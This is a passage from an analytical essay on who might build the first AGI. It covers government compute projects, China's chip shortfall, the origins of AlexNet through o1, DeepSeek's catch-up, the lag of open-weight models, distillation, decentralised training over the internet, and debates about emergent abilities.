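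If such a project built the first AGI, the government could reasonably be called its originator, although researchers from today's labs would probably do much of the work. Less ambitious national efforts already exist. Nvidia attributes 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", meaning projects to increase the AI capacity of countries other than the United States. Governments usually promote these projects, but companies own many of them.

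A government can also restrict a lab without owning its chips. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

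These actions affected who could use the models, but the labs had already trained them. If a government blocked the release of the first AGI, the lab would still have created it. A government would have more influence over where AGI originates if it stopped training runs or decided which labs could have chips.

### China's capacity

China has about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips, which is slightly more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025. That is enough in principle for a serious national project, but the chips are divided among many companies and come from both Nvidia and Huawei. A single Chinese lab could match OpenAI only if it controlled nearly all of them, so China has more to gain from pooling its chips than the United States does.

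Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, is small compared with its American counterparts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, about 8% of the 1.8 million it forecasts for Colossus 2 a year earlier.

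To make the estimate, the researchers measured the site's cooling equipment in satellite images and worked out how much heat it could remove. From this they calculated roughly how much electricity the chips could use. They estimated the mix of chips from Huawei's sales. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that they checked the result against the capacity of the site's substation and backup generators.

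China is limited more by the number and quality of its chips than by electricity. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* describes another campus in Inner Mongolia, where the company Envision built the first 120 megawatts in less than a year at about a fifth of the cost of comparable American projects. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while OpenAI's fleet has about 890. Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, so a Chinese data centre with the same power supply would have only 40% of the compute.

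Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. It also expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplying the two figures for each year implies that Nvidia would produce about 200 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028. A Chinese national project would therefore need to import, smuggle or rent large numbers of foreign chips, or find a method that needs far fewer chips.

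## Where past advances began and how fast others caught up

Past advances in AI give some evidence on whether a small group or a rich laboratory would make the next large one. Four of them led to most of today's leading models. The first was AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in photographs, followed by the transformer and then GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The fourth was OpenAI's o1, the first widely available reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a long series of steps before it answers.

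| Advance | Makers | People credited | Hardware for the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | University of Toronto | 3 | 2 gaming chips for five to six days |
| Transformer (2017) | Mainly Google | 8 | 8 chips for three and a half days |
| GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI | 31 | Part of a Microsoft cluster |
| o1 (2024) | OpenAI | More than 200 | Undisclosed |

### From AlexNet to reasoning models

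Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built AlexNet with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, for a contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per photograph, their entry missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Training took roughly 5×10¹⁷ FLOP, which one H100 would finish in about 20 minutes at the speed assumed earlier.

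The three researchers correctly wrote that faster chips and larger datasets would be enough to improve their results, although they were thinking of images and video, not language. They relied on photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group had collected and paid tens of thousands of online workers to label, and on a type of network that dated from the 1980s. In early 2013 Google bought the company the three had formed, so they were working for a large organisation within months of their success.

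The eight Google researchers who developed the transformer wanted to improve machine translation. The transformer's central mechanism, attention, lets a model weigh how relevant each word is to the others. Three university researchers had introduced it for translation in 2014. The Google team planned to extend the transformer to images, audio and video, but did not predict general-purpose assistants. The team was small and trained its final model on modest hardware, but it worked inside one of the world's richest companies, so the transformer is weaker evidence than AlexNet that independent small teams can make major advances.

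Google introduced the transformer in 2017, but OpenAI was the first to scale it up, in its GPT models. Four OpenAI researchers trained the first GPT in 2018, using eight chips for a month. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1×10²³ FLOP, roughly 14,000 times as much as the larger of the two original transformer models. With H100s at $2 an hour, the same run would now cost about $440,000.

The scaling laws that OpenAI's researchers published a few months before GPT-3 gave them good reason to expect it to work. They tested whether a larger model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and it could. They were less sure what would follow. Sam Altman said in the summer of 2020 that the excitement about GPT-3 was "way too much", and the popularity of ChatGPT two years later surprised the company.

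OpenAI recognized the importance of o1 much sooner. On a difficult American school mathematics exam, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI reported that accuracy rose steadily as o1 received more reinforcement learning and as it spent longer on each problem, so the company had two more ways to improve its models with compute. This advance also had a precursor that required few resources. In 2022, Google researchers showed that existing models solved more problems if the prompt encouraged them to write out their steps.

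In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI's gains between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from the shift to reasoning and from training after the first stage. He examined the company's figures on how well its models predict text after that first stage. GPT-5.2 did little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier.

### Small groups, large systems

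Small groups produced AlexNet and the transformer on hardware that a university could buy. GPT-3 and o1 came from an organisation that took existing ideas and spent far more on them. AlexNet is the closest precedent for a small team building artificial general intelligence, because three academics using two gaming chips beat everyone else in the field. But AlexNet only started a line of research, and those two chips would have needed roughly 10,000 years to train GPT-3.

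Companies now build nearly all notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 from 2025. Companies made 87 of them (91.6%) on their own and five more with universities, while universities alone made one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

The list comes from Epoch AI, whose staff choose models that advance the state of the art, have historical significance or attract many citations. State-of-the-art models are expensive, so the first criterion favours companies. The list also leaves out advances that are not models, such as FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention. A team led by Stanford researchers published it in 2022, and it became a standard tool for training large models.

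Careful work can also make up for some lack of scale. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, built a model that gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights. Stanford HAI attributes this to better selection and cleaning of the training data. However, Grok 4 had come out months earlier, so the institute had matched existing results on some tests without surpassing them.

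Four cases are too few to give a reliable rate. Only AlexNet came from a university, but if universities had an even chance of producing each breakthrough, they would still produce at most one of the four 31% of the time. Anyone choosing the cases today also knows which ideas succeeded, and small groups whose promising methods failed have mostly been forgotten. All four advances belong to a single line of development, so they are a poor guide to where a completely different method would come from.

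### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a lab that caught up with much less compute than the leaders. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund he had co-founded, which used AI to trade shares. High-Flyer had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022.

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model with 671 billion weights. V3 is a mixture of experts, so it uses only 37 billion weights for each token, which greatly reduces the computation needed for training. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the US export rules of the time. The engineers did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision and arranged the work so the chips could calculate while exchanging data.

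DeepSeek reported that the final run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this figure left out earlier research and experiments on the design, algorithms and data, and it also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Many news reports still treated it as the cost of creating the model. If the final run accounted for between 9.6% and 22.6% of DeepSeek's research compute spending, as at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, that spending would total $25 million to $58 million, or about 1% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

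V3 was close to the best non-reasoning models then on sale. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, gave it 94.1 on a composite of four benchmarks, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, followed in January 2025. The developers started from V3 and rewarded it for correct answers to problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers a computer could check. In a preliminary experiment they gave the model no examples of reasoning to imitate, and its score on a 2024 mathematics exam still rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on that exam, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. On PhD-level science questions R1 scored 71.5%, a little behind o1's 75.7%. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

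DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI announced o1, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. The DeepSeek app briefly became more popular than ChatGPT in Apple's app store, and Nvidia's share price fell by almost 20% within days. But R1 had caught up only with the model OpenAI was selling, not with its best one. OpenAI had already announced its next reasoning model, o3, in December 2024, with a score of 96.7% on the same mathematics exam.

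DeepSeek is good evidence that a lab outside the leading group can reproduce a major advance quickly. But it is weak evidence that a small team in a basement could do the same, because its papers credit about 200 people and its wealthy parent company had thousands of chips. Liang still thought hardware mattered. He told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

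### How far behind open-weight models are

DeepSeek released the weights of V3 and R1, and several other Chinese developers have since done the same with their best models. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes releasing weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Without those, outsiders usually can't repeat the original training run.

In late 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in July. The company announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November.

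One way to measure an open-weight model's lag is to count the days since the release of the first closed model with the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index, a scale that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. On the day Moonshot released the weights, K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. By the same method, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

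Another approach is to compare scores on the same day, but the result depends heavily on the choice of tests. On an older version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro scored 55, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 3 points behind the leader. On 27 October, four days after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version in which 60% of the index depends on questions or answers that developers cannot see. K3.1 Pro now scored 46, GPT-6 Astra 57 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, 58. K3.1 Pro's gap to the leader had grown from 3 points to 12, although none of the models had changed.

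Developers may train on material that resembles public tests, which would inflate their models' scores. But the new index also changed the subjects, and K3.1 Pro's abilities are uneven. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that the model beat GPT-6 Astra by 65.7% to 58.2% on general tasks in a computer terminal but lost by 38.1% to 68.1% on scientific ones. The new index gave the scientific test more weight. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, compares private and public tests more directly. It found that open models trailed by about 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

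Estimates of how far behind a model is can therefore differ widely. A chart in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* put DeepSeek V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind on the older Artificial Analysis index, the smallest gap the chart had recorded. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind on nine benchmarks, including two it had reason to think the developers had never seen.

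Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its October estimate for computer security was six to seven months. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a similar lag for security in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The best open-weight model it had tested trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in earlier tests. A reasonable overall range for late 2026 is three to eight months, though the shorter estimates are more exposed to the problem of public tests.

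A constant lag can mean a growing difference in ability if progress speeds up. At the pace METR measured in early 2025, when time horizons doubled every seven months, a model 93 days ahead could handle tasks 1.35 times as long. If they double every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest figures, the same lead means tasks about 1.8 times as long.

Nearly all these comparisons use publicly available models. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as OpenAI had with o3. The text-prediction figures that Mowshowitz examined included an unreleased OpenAI model that was ahead of GPT-6.2, then the company's best public model. Chinese labs also have unreleased models, so the gap between the best private models could be larger or smaller than the gap between the best public ones. If the first AGI appeared inside a lab, comparisons of public models might not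 show it for months.

### Catching up and getting ahead

Catching up takes much less compute than leading. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train and scored 147.4 on Epoch's index in July 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP and scored 148.2 in January 2026, so Moonshot matched Grok 4 in about six and a half months with about 1/86 of the training compute. The estimate for Grok 4 is rough, but even if it is several times too high, Kimi K2.5 took far less compute. xAI also may not have used its compute especially well, since GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored higher than either model with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute.

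Followers also skip many of the leaders' experiments. DeepSeek could see from OpenAI's work that long reinforcement learning runs would produce a good reasoner, which OpenAI had to discover for itself. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects describes R1 as the work of a lab that switched very quickly to a new method, and Kimi K3 as the result of scaling up known methods with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI had.

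A small team could also start from an open-weight model, if it had the hardware to run one. K3.1 Pro, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, which IT之家 reports take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, far too much for a home computer. Eighteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could just hold them. At $2 an hour each, the chips would cost $36 an hour, which a start-up can afford. It could then try its own ideas on a model a few months behind the frontier, although reinforcement learning on a model this large would require many more chips.

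No follower has yet taken the overall lead. Artificial Analysis noted in July 2026 that one or two labs at a time had held first place for most of the period since late 2022. That summer was unusually close, with six labs, including Moonshot and Z.ai, having a model within ten points of the top. By late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the new index. A follower can still lead in a particular skill, as K3.1 Pro did when it beat every closed model in Moonshot's comparison on a test of long software tasks, but AGI would require a lead across many skills at once.

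### How much distillation explains

Some of the catching up may come from distillation. A developer sends many thousands of questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, removes the bad ones and trains its own model to produce similar text. Its model learns from worked solutions instead of having to find them by trial and error.

DeepSeek tested how much this helps by training a much smaller open-weight model from Alibaba on 800,000 examples, most of them produced by R1. That model scored 72.6% on the mathematics exam described above. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with its own reinforcement learning instead scored 47.0%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that going beyond the current limits of AI might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

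Distillation is controversial only when a lab uses a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek doing this. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that its web data might contain text they had produced. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it. The rise from 15.6% to 71.0% without any reasoning examples makes it likely that DeepSeek reproduced the main method itself.

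According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, many people believe that distillation explains Chinese labs' great advances, but several of those labs deny it. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz says he thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, but that this is far from the whole explanation for Kimi K3's gains. He attributes many of them to the model's size, as it was the largest open-weight model yet. Its score also fell exactly on the earlier trend for Chinese models.

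Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind leading American models at exploiting software flaws, and The Decoder suggests distillation, or training on another model's outputs, as a possible reason. That would make sense if the other model refused to write such attacks, because its outputs would then contain no examples for Kimi K3 to learn from. But a shortage of compute or different priorities at Moonshot could also explain the gap.

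A better test of how much Chinese labs depend on distillation may be under way. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026 and that leading labs increasingly hide their models' reasoning. If Chinese labs depend heavily on distillation, they should fall further behind, and Tom's Hardware gives an estimate of nine months. In late November K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the new index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 18 points, up from 12 a month earlier. But the United States also tightened its controls on rented chips in November, so either change could explain a growing gap over the next year. The November figures are too early to reflect much of either change, and mostly reflect Anthropic's release of a better model.

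The answer affects who could build AGI first. Suppose the leading labs stalled for a year because their methods reached a limit or a government ordered a pause. A follower that mostly learned from their outputs would catch up and then stall too, because it would have no better model to learn from. A follower that had built up its own research, as DeepSeek seems to have done with R1, could keep going and reach AGI before the leading labs.

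## Experiments in training models over the internet

DeepSeek had far fewer chips than the leading labs, but a single company controlled them all. Decentralised training instead uses many separately owned computers, connected over the internet, to train one model, so universities, small companies and people with gaming computers can pool their hardware. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish it from distributed training, in which one company spreads a training run across several data centres. If decentralised training worked well enough, many small owners might together match a frontier lab.

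### Why home connections are too slow

In the simplest method, every participant, or node, keeps a full copy of the model and works on different text. After each batch of text, the nodes calculate how every weight should change and average their results before any of them continues. Inside a data centre this exchange is quick. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long it would take for a model like DeepSeek V3 on home connections that upload 60 megabits per second:

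- V3's training text was 14.8 trillion tokens. At about 63 million tokens per update, training takes 235,000 updates.
- Each update involves sending and receiving a 32-bit number for each of 671 billion weights, or about 43 trillion bits.
- At 60 million bits per second, that takes about eight days.
- 235,000 updates of eight days each take about 5,000 years.

If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the largest possible model would have about 600 million weights, less than a thousandth of V3's.

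### How to send less data

The simplest remedy is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each node trains alone for many steps before the nodes pool their progress. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives the formula for the pooled update:

Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ_old − θₘ)

M is the number of nodes, θ_old is the set of weights they all started from, and θₘ is the set that node m has reached. DiLoCo treats Δ as the direction for one large training step, adds some momentum from earlier rounds, and gives every node the resulting weights. In the DiLoCo experiments, nodes could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. Exchanging only every 500 steps would cut V3's 5,000 years to about ten.

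Nodes can also round each number they send from 32 bits to 4, which cuts the traffic by another factor of eight and brings ten years down to 15 months.

Nodes can also reduce the data they send by sending only the largest changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which nodes sent 64 of every 4,096 numbers, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Each update was therefore (4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14), or about 146, times smaller than one containing every number at 32 bits. Each node recorded what it had left out and carried most of it over to the next update, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send.

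Combined with 500 steps between exchanges, this compression would in principle cut the transfer time from 5,000 years to 25 days. But Covenant's nodes took only 30 steps between exchanges, and at that rate V3's transfers would take about 14 months. Nobody has shown that a model of V3's size would learn well with both this much compression and 500 steps between exchanges. Nodes can avoid some of the remaining delay by sending one part of the model while they continue training.

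All these methods require every node to hold the whole model. Even at 8 bits each, V3's weights would fill nine H100s, and training needs much more memory than that. The alternative is to split the model so that each node holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the start-up Pluralis Research did this. Each node would normally have to send about 671 million bits at a time, which takes more than three seconds on a 200-megabit connection. Pluralis designed the layers so that a much shorter list of numbers carried the same information, which cut the traffic about a hundredfold.

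Splitting a model between nodes works better when the model is larger. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data that nodes exchange but quadruples the computation they do between exchanges, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

Reinforcement learning is the easiest stage of training to distribute across many computers. Each node downloads recent weights, attempts some problems and returns its attempts to a central trainer, without contacting any other node. The attempts are still useful if the weights are a few steps out of date. In Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*, scattered Apple computers generated the attempts, and the share of unseen problems the model solved on the first try rose from 29% to 63%. As labs devote more compute to reinforcement learning, home computers could in principle do a larger share of training.

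### What the savings cost

DiLoCo works less well as the number of nodes grows. Epoch AI reports that going from one node to eight does as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a data centre (1.5^(log₈ 10,000)) to produce an equally good model. This is a long extrapolation from eight nodes, so the real penalty could be quite different. A penalty that grows with the number of nodes favours using a few powerful nodes over thousands of gaming computers.

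Nodes also lose time exchanging data. Covenant's nodes spent 70 seconds on this for every 20 minutes of calculation, so they were calculating about 94.5% of the time. Pluralis split its model among weaker machines, which processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional system of H100s. The model's training loss stayed close to that of a comparison run in a data centre.

Open networks must also deal with unreliable and dishonest participants. During Pluralis's 40-day run, nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. Covenant's software tested how much each node's update improved the model, and penalised nodes that seemed to have copied another node's work. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz recalls that his team's first public run, in June 2025, failed almost immediately because of overload and deliberate attacks. Epoch AI nevertheless expects that engineers can solve these problems,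 and thinks much larger runs are technically feasible.

### The main runs

The table lists four runs that trained a model from scratch. The compute for Pluralis-8B was measured, and the other compute figures are estimated as 6 × weights × tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
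| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10²² | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10²³ | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10²³ | 67.1% on MMLU |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1×10²² | Loss close to a data-centre run |

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100s in 14 groups. Epoch AI found its general ability similar to that of a conventionally trained model from the same period with about the same compute, although its score looks poor. Consilience, from Nous Research, did no better than guessing on MMLU but much better than chance on some easier tests.

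Covenant-72B is the best evidence that separate owners can train a reasonably capable model together. At least 70 participants contributed, about 17 at a time. The model scored slightly higher on MMLU than Meta's LLaMA-2-70B (65.6%), which was trained on nearly twice as much text, but lower on some other tests. The two models used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. LLaMA 2 was also an old model by then. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark thought people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but found it a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

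Few individuals could have joined, because each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which Cruz says cost about $50 an hour to rent. The whole run was also small enough for one company to do alone, since the same computation on rented H100s would cost about $660,000 at the speed and $2 hourly price assumed earlier.

People with gaming chips could help train Pluralis-8B, and 330 contributors' nodes took part. But Pluralis supplied 92% of the computing power early in the run, and its machines handled the first and last parts of the model throughout. An earlier run attracted more contributors but did much less training. In that run, according to Pluralis, more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips helped train a model with 7.5 billion weights on 36.6 billion tokens.

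The results for reinforcement learning are mixed. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by further training an existing 32-billion-weight model on more than 800 nodes. The nodes that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which the finished model seemed to do worse than the original, though the cause may have been the reinforcement learning itself rather than the use of scattered computers. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports a better result from further training over the internet, with a 36-billion-weight model nearly matching the company's earlier 70-billion-weight model.

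Some projects have involved models with more weights than Covenant-72B, but a large model can still receive little training. Orion-100B had 100 billion weights and was trained on 48 chips in five American data centres. Cruz stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. It used about 6.6×10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/700 of Covenant's compute, and was meant only to test the system. 0G Labs (2026) states that it trained a 107-billion-weight model in July 2025. In March 2026 it began training the model again in public and promised to release the weights at the end, which would let others check the model's quality.

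Bittensor, the network Covenant used, also planned to train a model with a trillion weights. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the plan as a gamble after a governance crisis. A competition on the same part of the network has produced dendriteholdings' *Teutonic I*, a model with 10 billion weights, but no trillion-weight model appears to have followed. In September 2026, Pluralis' *What is Agora?* listed a test of a 13-billion-weight model on 62.4 billion tokens, which took about 1% of the compute used for Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B therefore appears to have used the most compute of any decentralised run completed in 2026.

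### Whether the gap could close

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest runs of any kind, such as Grok 4's. The compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year. Epoch AI expected parity after about five and a half years, in mid-2031. A 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years, so five and a half years implies a gap closer to 2,000-fold.

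Progress in 2026 was much slower than the trend. Epoch AI had estimated that the largest decentralised runs used between 6×10²² and 6×10²³ FLOP, so 20-fold growth would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used less than a twentieth of that. The gap between decentralised runs and the largest run did not necessarily widen, because Grok 4's training run was still the largest known in mid-2026.

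Epoch AI used two older projects to estimate how large a decentralised network could become. One was Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, and which peaked at 2.43×10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, 100 days of training would total about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, close to GPT-4's total but only a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's. Kryś and colleagues caution that AI training is a very different kind of work, so the total is a rough guide to how much useful hardware volunteers might offer.

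Bitcoin gives a higher limit for decentralised training. Its miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would pay for an AI data centre of roughly one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3×10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's machines cannot train AI models, so the comparison shows only how much money a decentralised network can attract. Bitcoin pays its miners, and a training network would probably have to pay its contributors too. It would also compete with the labs for chips.

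From these cases, Epoch AI concluded that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that their rapid growth could last three to six years. These estimates are inconsistent, because at 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. If frontier training kept growing fivefold a year, a decentralised run at the upper limit would still be about 16 times smaller than the largest frontier run. Epoch AI's own figures therefore, if anything, strengthen its conclusion that decentralised runs will not catch up this decade. Decentralised training also reduces performance, which would put the network further behind.

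Better ways to train over slow connections give small owners no lasting advantage, because the frontier labs can use them too. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Its newer version of DiLoCo also reduces the time lost to hardware failures. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, a system divided into 16 independent groups spent 86% of its time on useful work, compared with 40% for a single tightly connected system.

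Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) argues that decentralised networks could beat the large companies, much as personal computers displaced mainframes, because they can use hardware people already own and electricity wherever it is cheap. The analogy is weak because a single personal computer was useful to its owner, whereas a training network needs an enormous number of chips to rival a lab. A few large companies also own most of the world's AI chips. Networks would have a better chance if AGI needed much less compute than a frontier training run, but then a single small team might not need a network.

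### Who would own the result

A decentralised AGI project would still be deliberate. The organisations behind these runs chose the model, the training data and the objective, and the participants knew they were helping to train a model. Pluralis also ran a central service that checked each machine's hardware and software before admitting it.

Training over the internet could change who owns a model. In Pluralis's system, no contributor needs to hold the complete weights, and Avraham and colleagues describe a way to prevent anyone from extracting them from a node. The aim is for contributors to keep the value of the model they trained. If such a network produced the first AGI, thousands of people could have a claim to own it, even if a small group designed it.

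Shared control could also make it harder to stop a model's training or use. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralised network might have no obvious point at which anyone could do either. No training network was fully decentralised when they wrote in 2025, but several developers were working towards it.

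## Experiments on abilities that nobody planned

Like a large lab, the organisers of a decentralised training run intend to build a model, but they may not foresee everything it will be able to do. Researchers often call an unforeseen ability "emergent", but they also use the word for an ability that a group has and none of its members has. An unforeseen ability in a single model still comes from whoever trained it, so only a group ability could support the patchwork account, in which general intelligence arises in a network that nobody designed to have it.

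### Sudden jumps in larger models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and gives dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores jumped once training compute reached about 2×10²² FLOP. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped similarly at about 10²³ FLOP.

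In another test, models had to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was at fault. PaLM, a later Google model trained with about 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP, beat chance without the major design changes they had suggested. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models, and that further scaling might produce more of them.

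In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets credit only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p²⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
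|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 12.2% |
| 95% | 35.8% |

Each five-point rise in accuracy per step roughly triples the success rate on the whole task. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model with a 1.2% success rate would score zero on a 50-question test more than half the time, so it would seem to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many digits were wrong, instead of giving credit only for perfect answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, involved two scoring rules, one for multiple-choice questions and one that required an exact match.

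A jump in success on a whole task is easier to predict when success on the individual steps improves smoothly and someone measures it. The jump still matters in practice. A company that needs all 20 steps done can do little with an agent that succeeds 1% of the time, but it may have a use for one that succeeds 36% of the time if the company can check the results.

### What later work found

Continuous scores can mislead too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions. This score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, so lower is better. With four options, each correct equally often, a model that always gives the first option 100% averages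 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, although neither model's answers depend on the question. The paper concludes that some abilities appear only once a model's training loss falls below a certain point, and that continuous scores do not remove this threshold.

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tests in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped, fell, moved erratically or showed no trend. The pattern could also change between studies of the same test. On a common-sense test, one set of models improved steadily while another set's scores rose and fell, perhaps because the researchers had set up the test differently.

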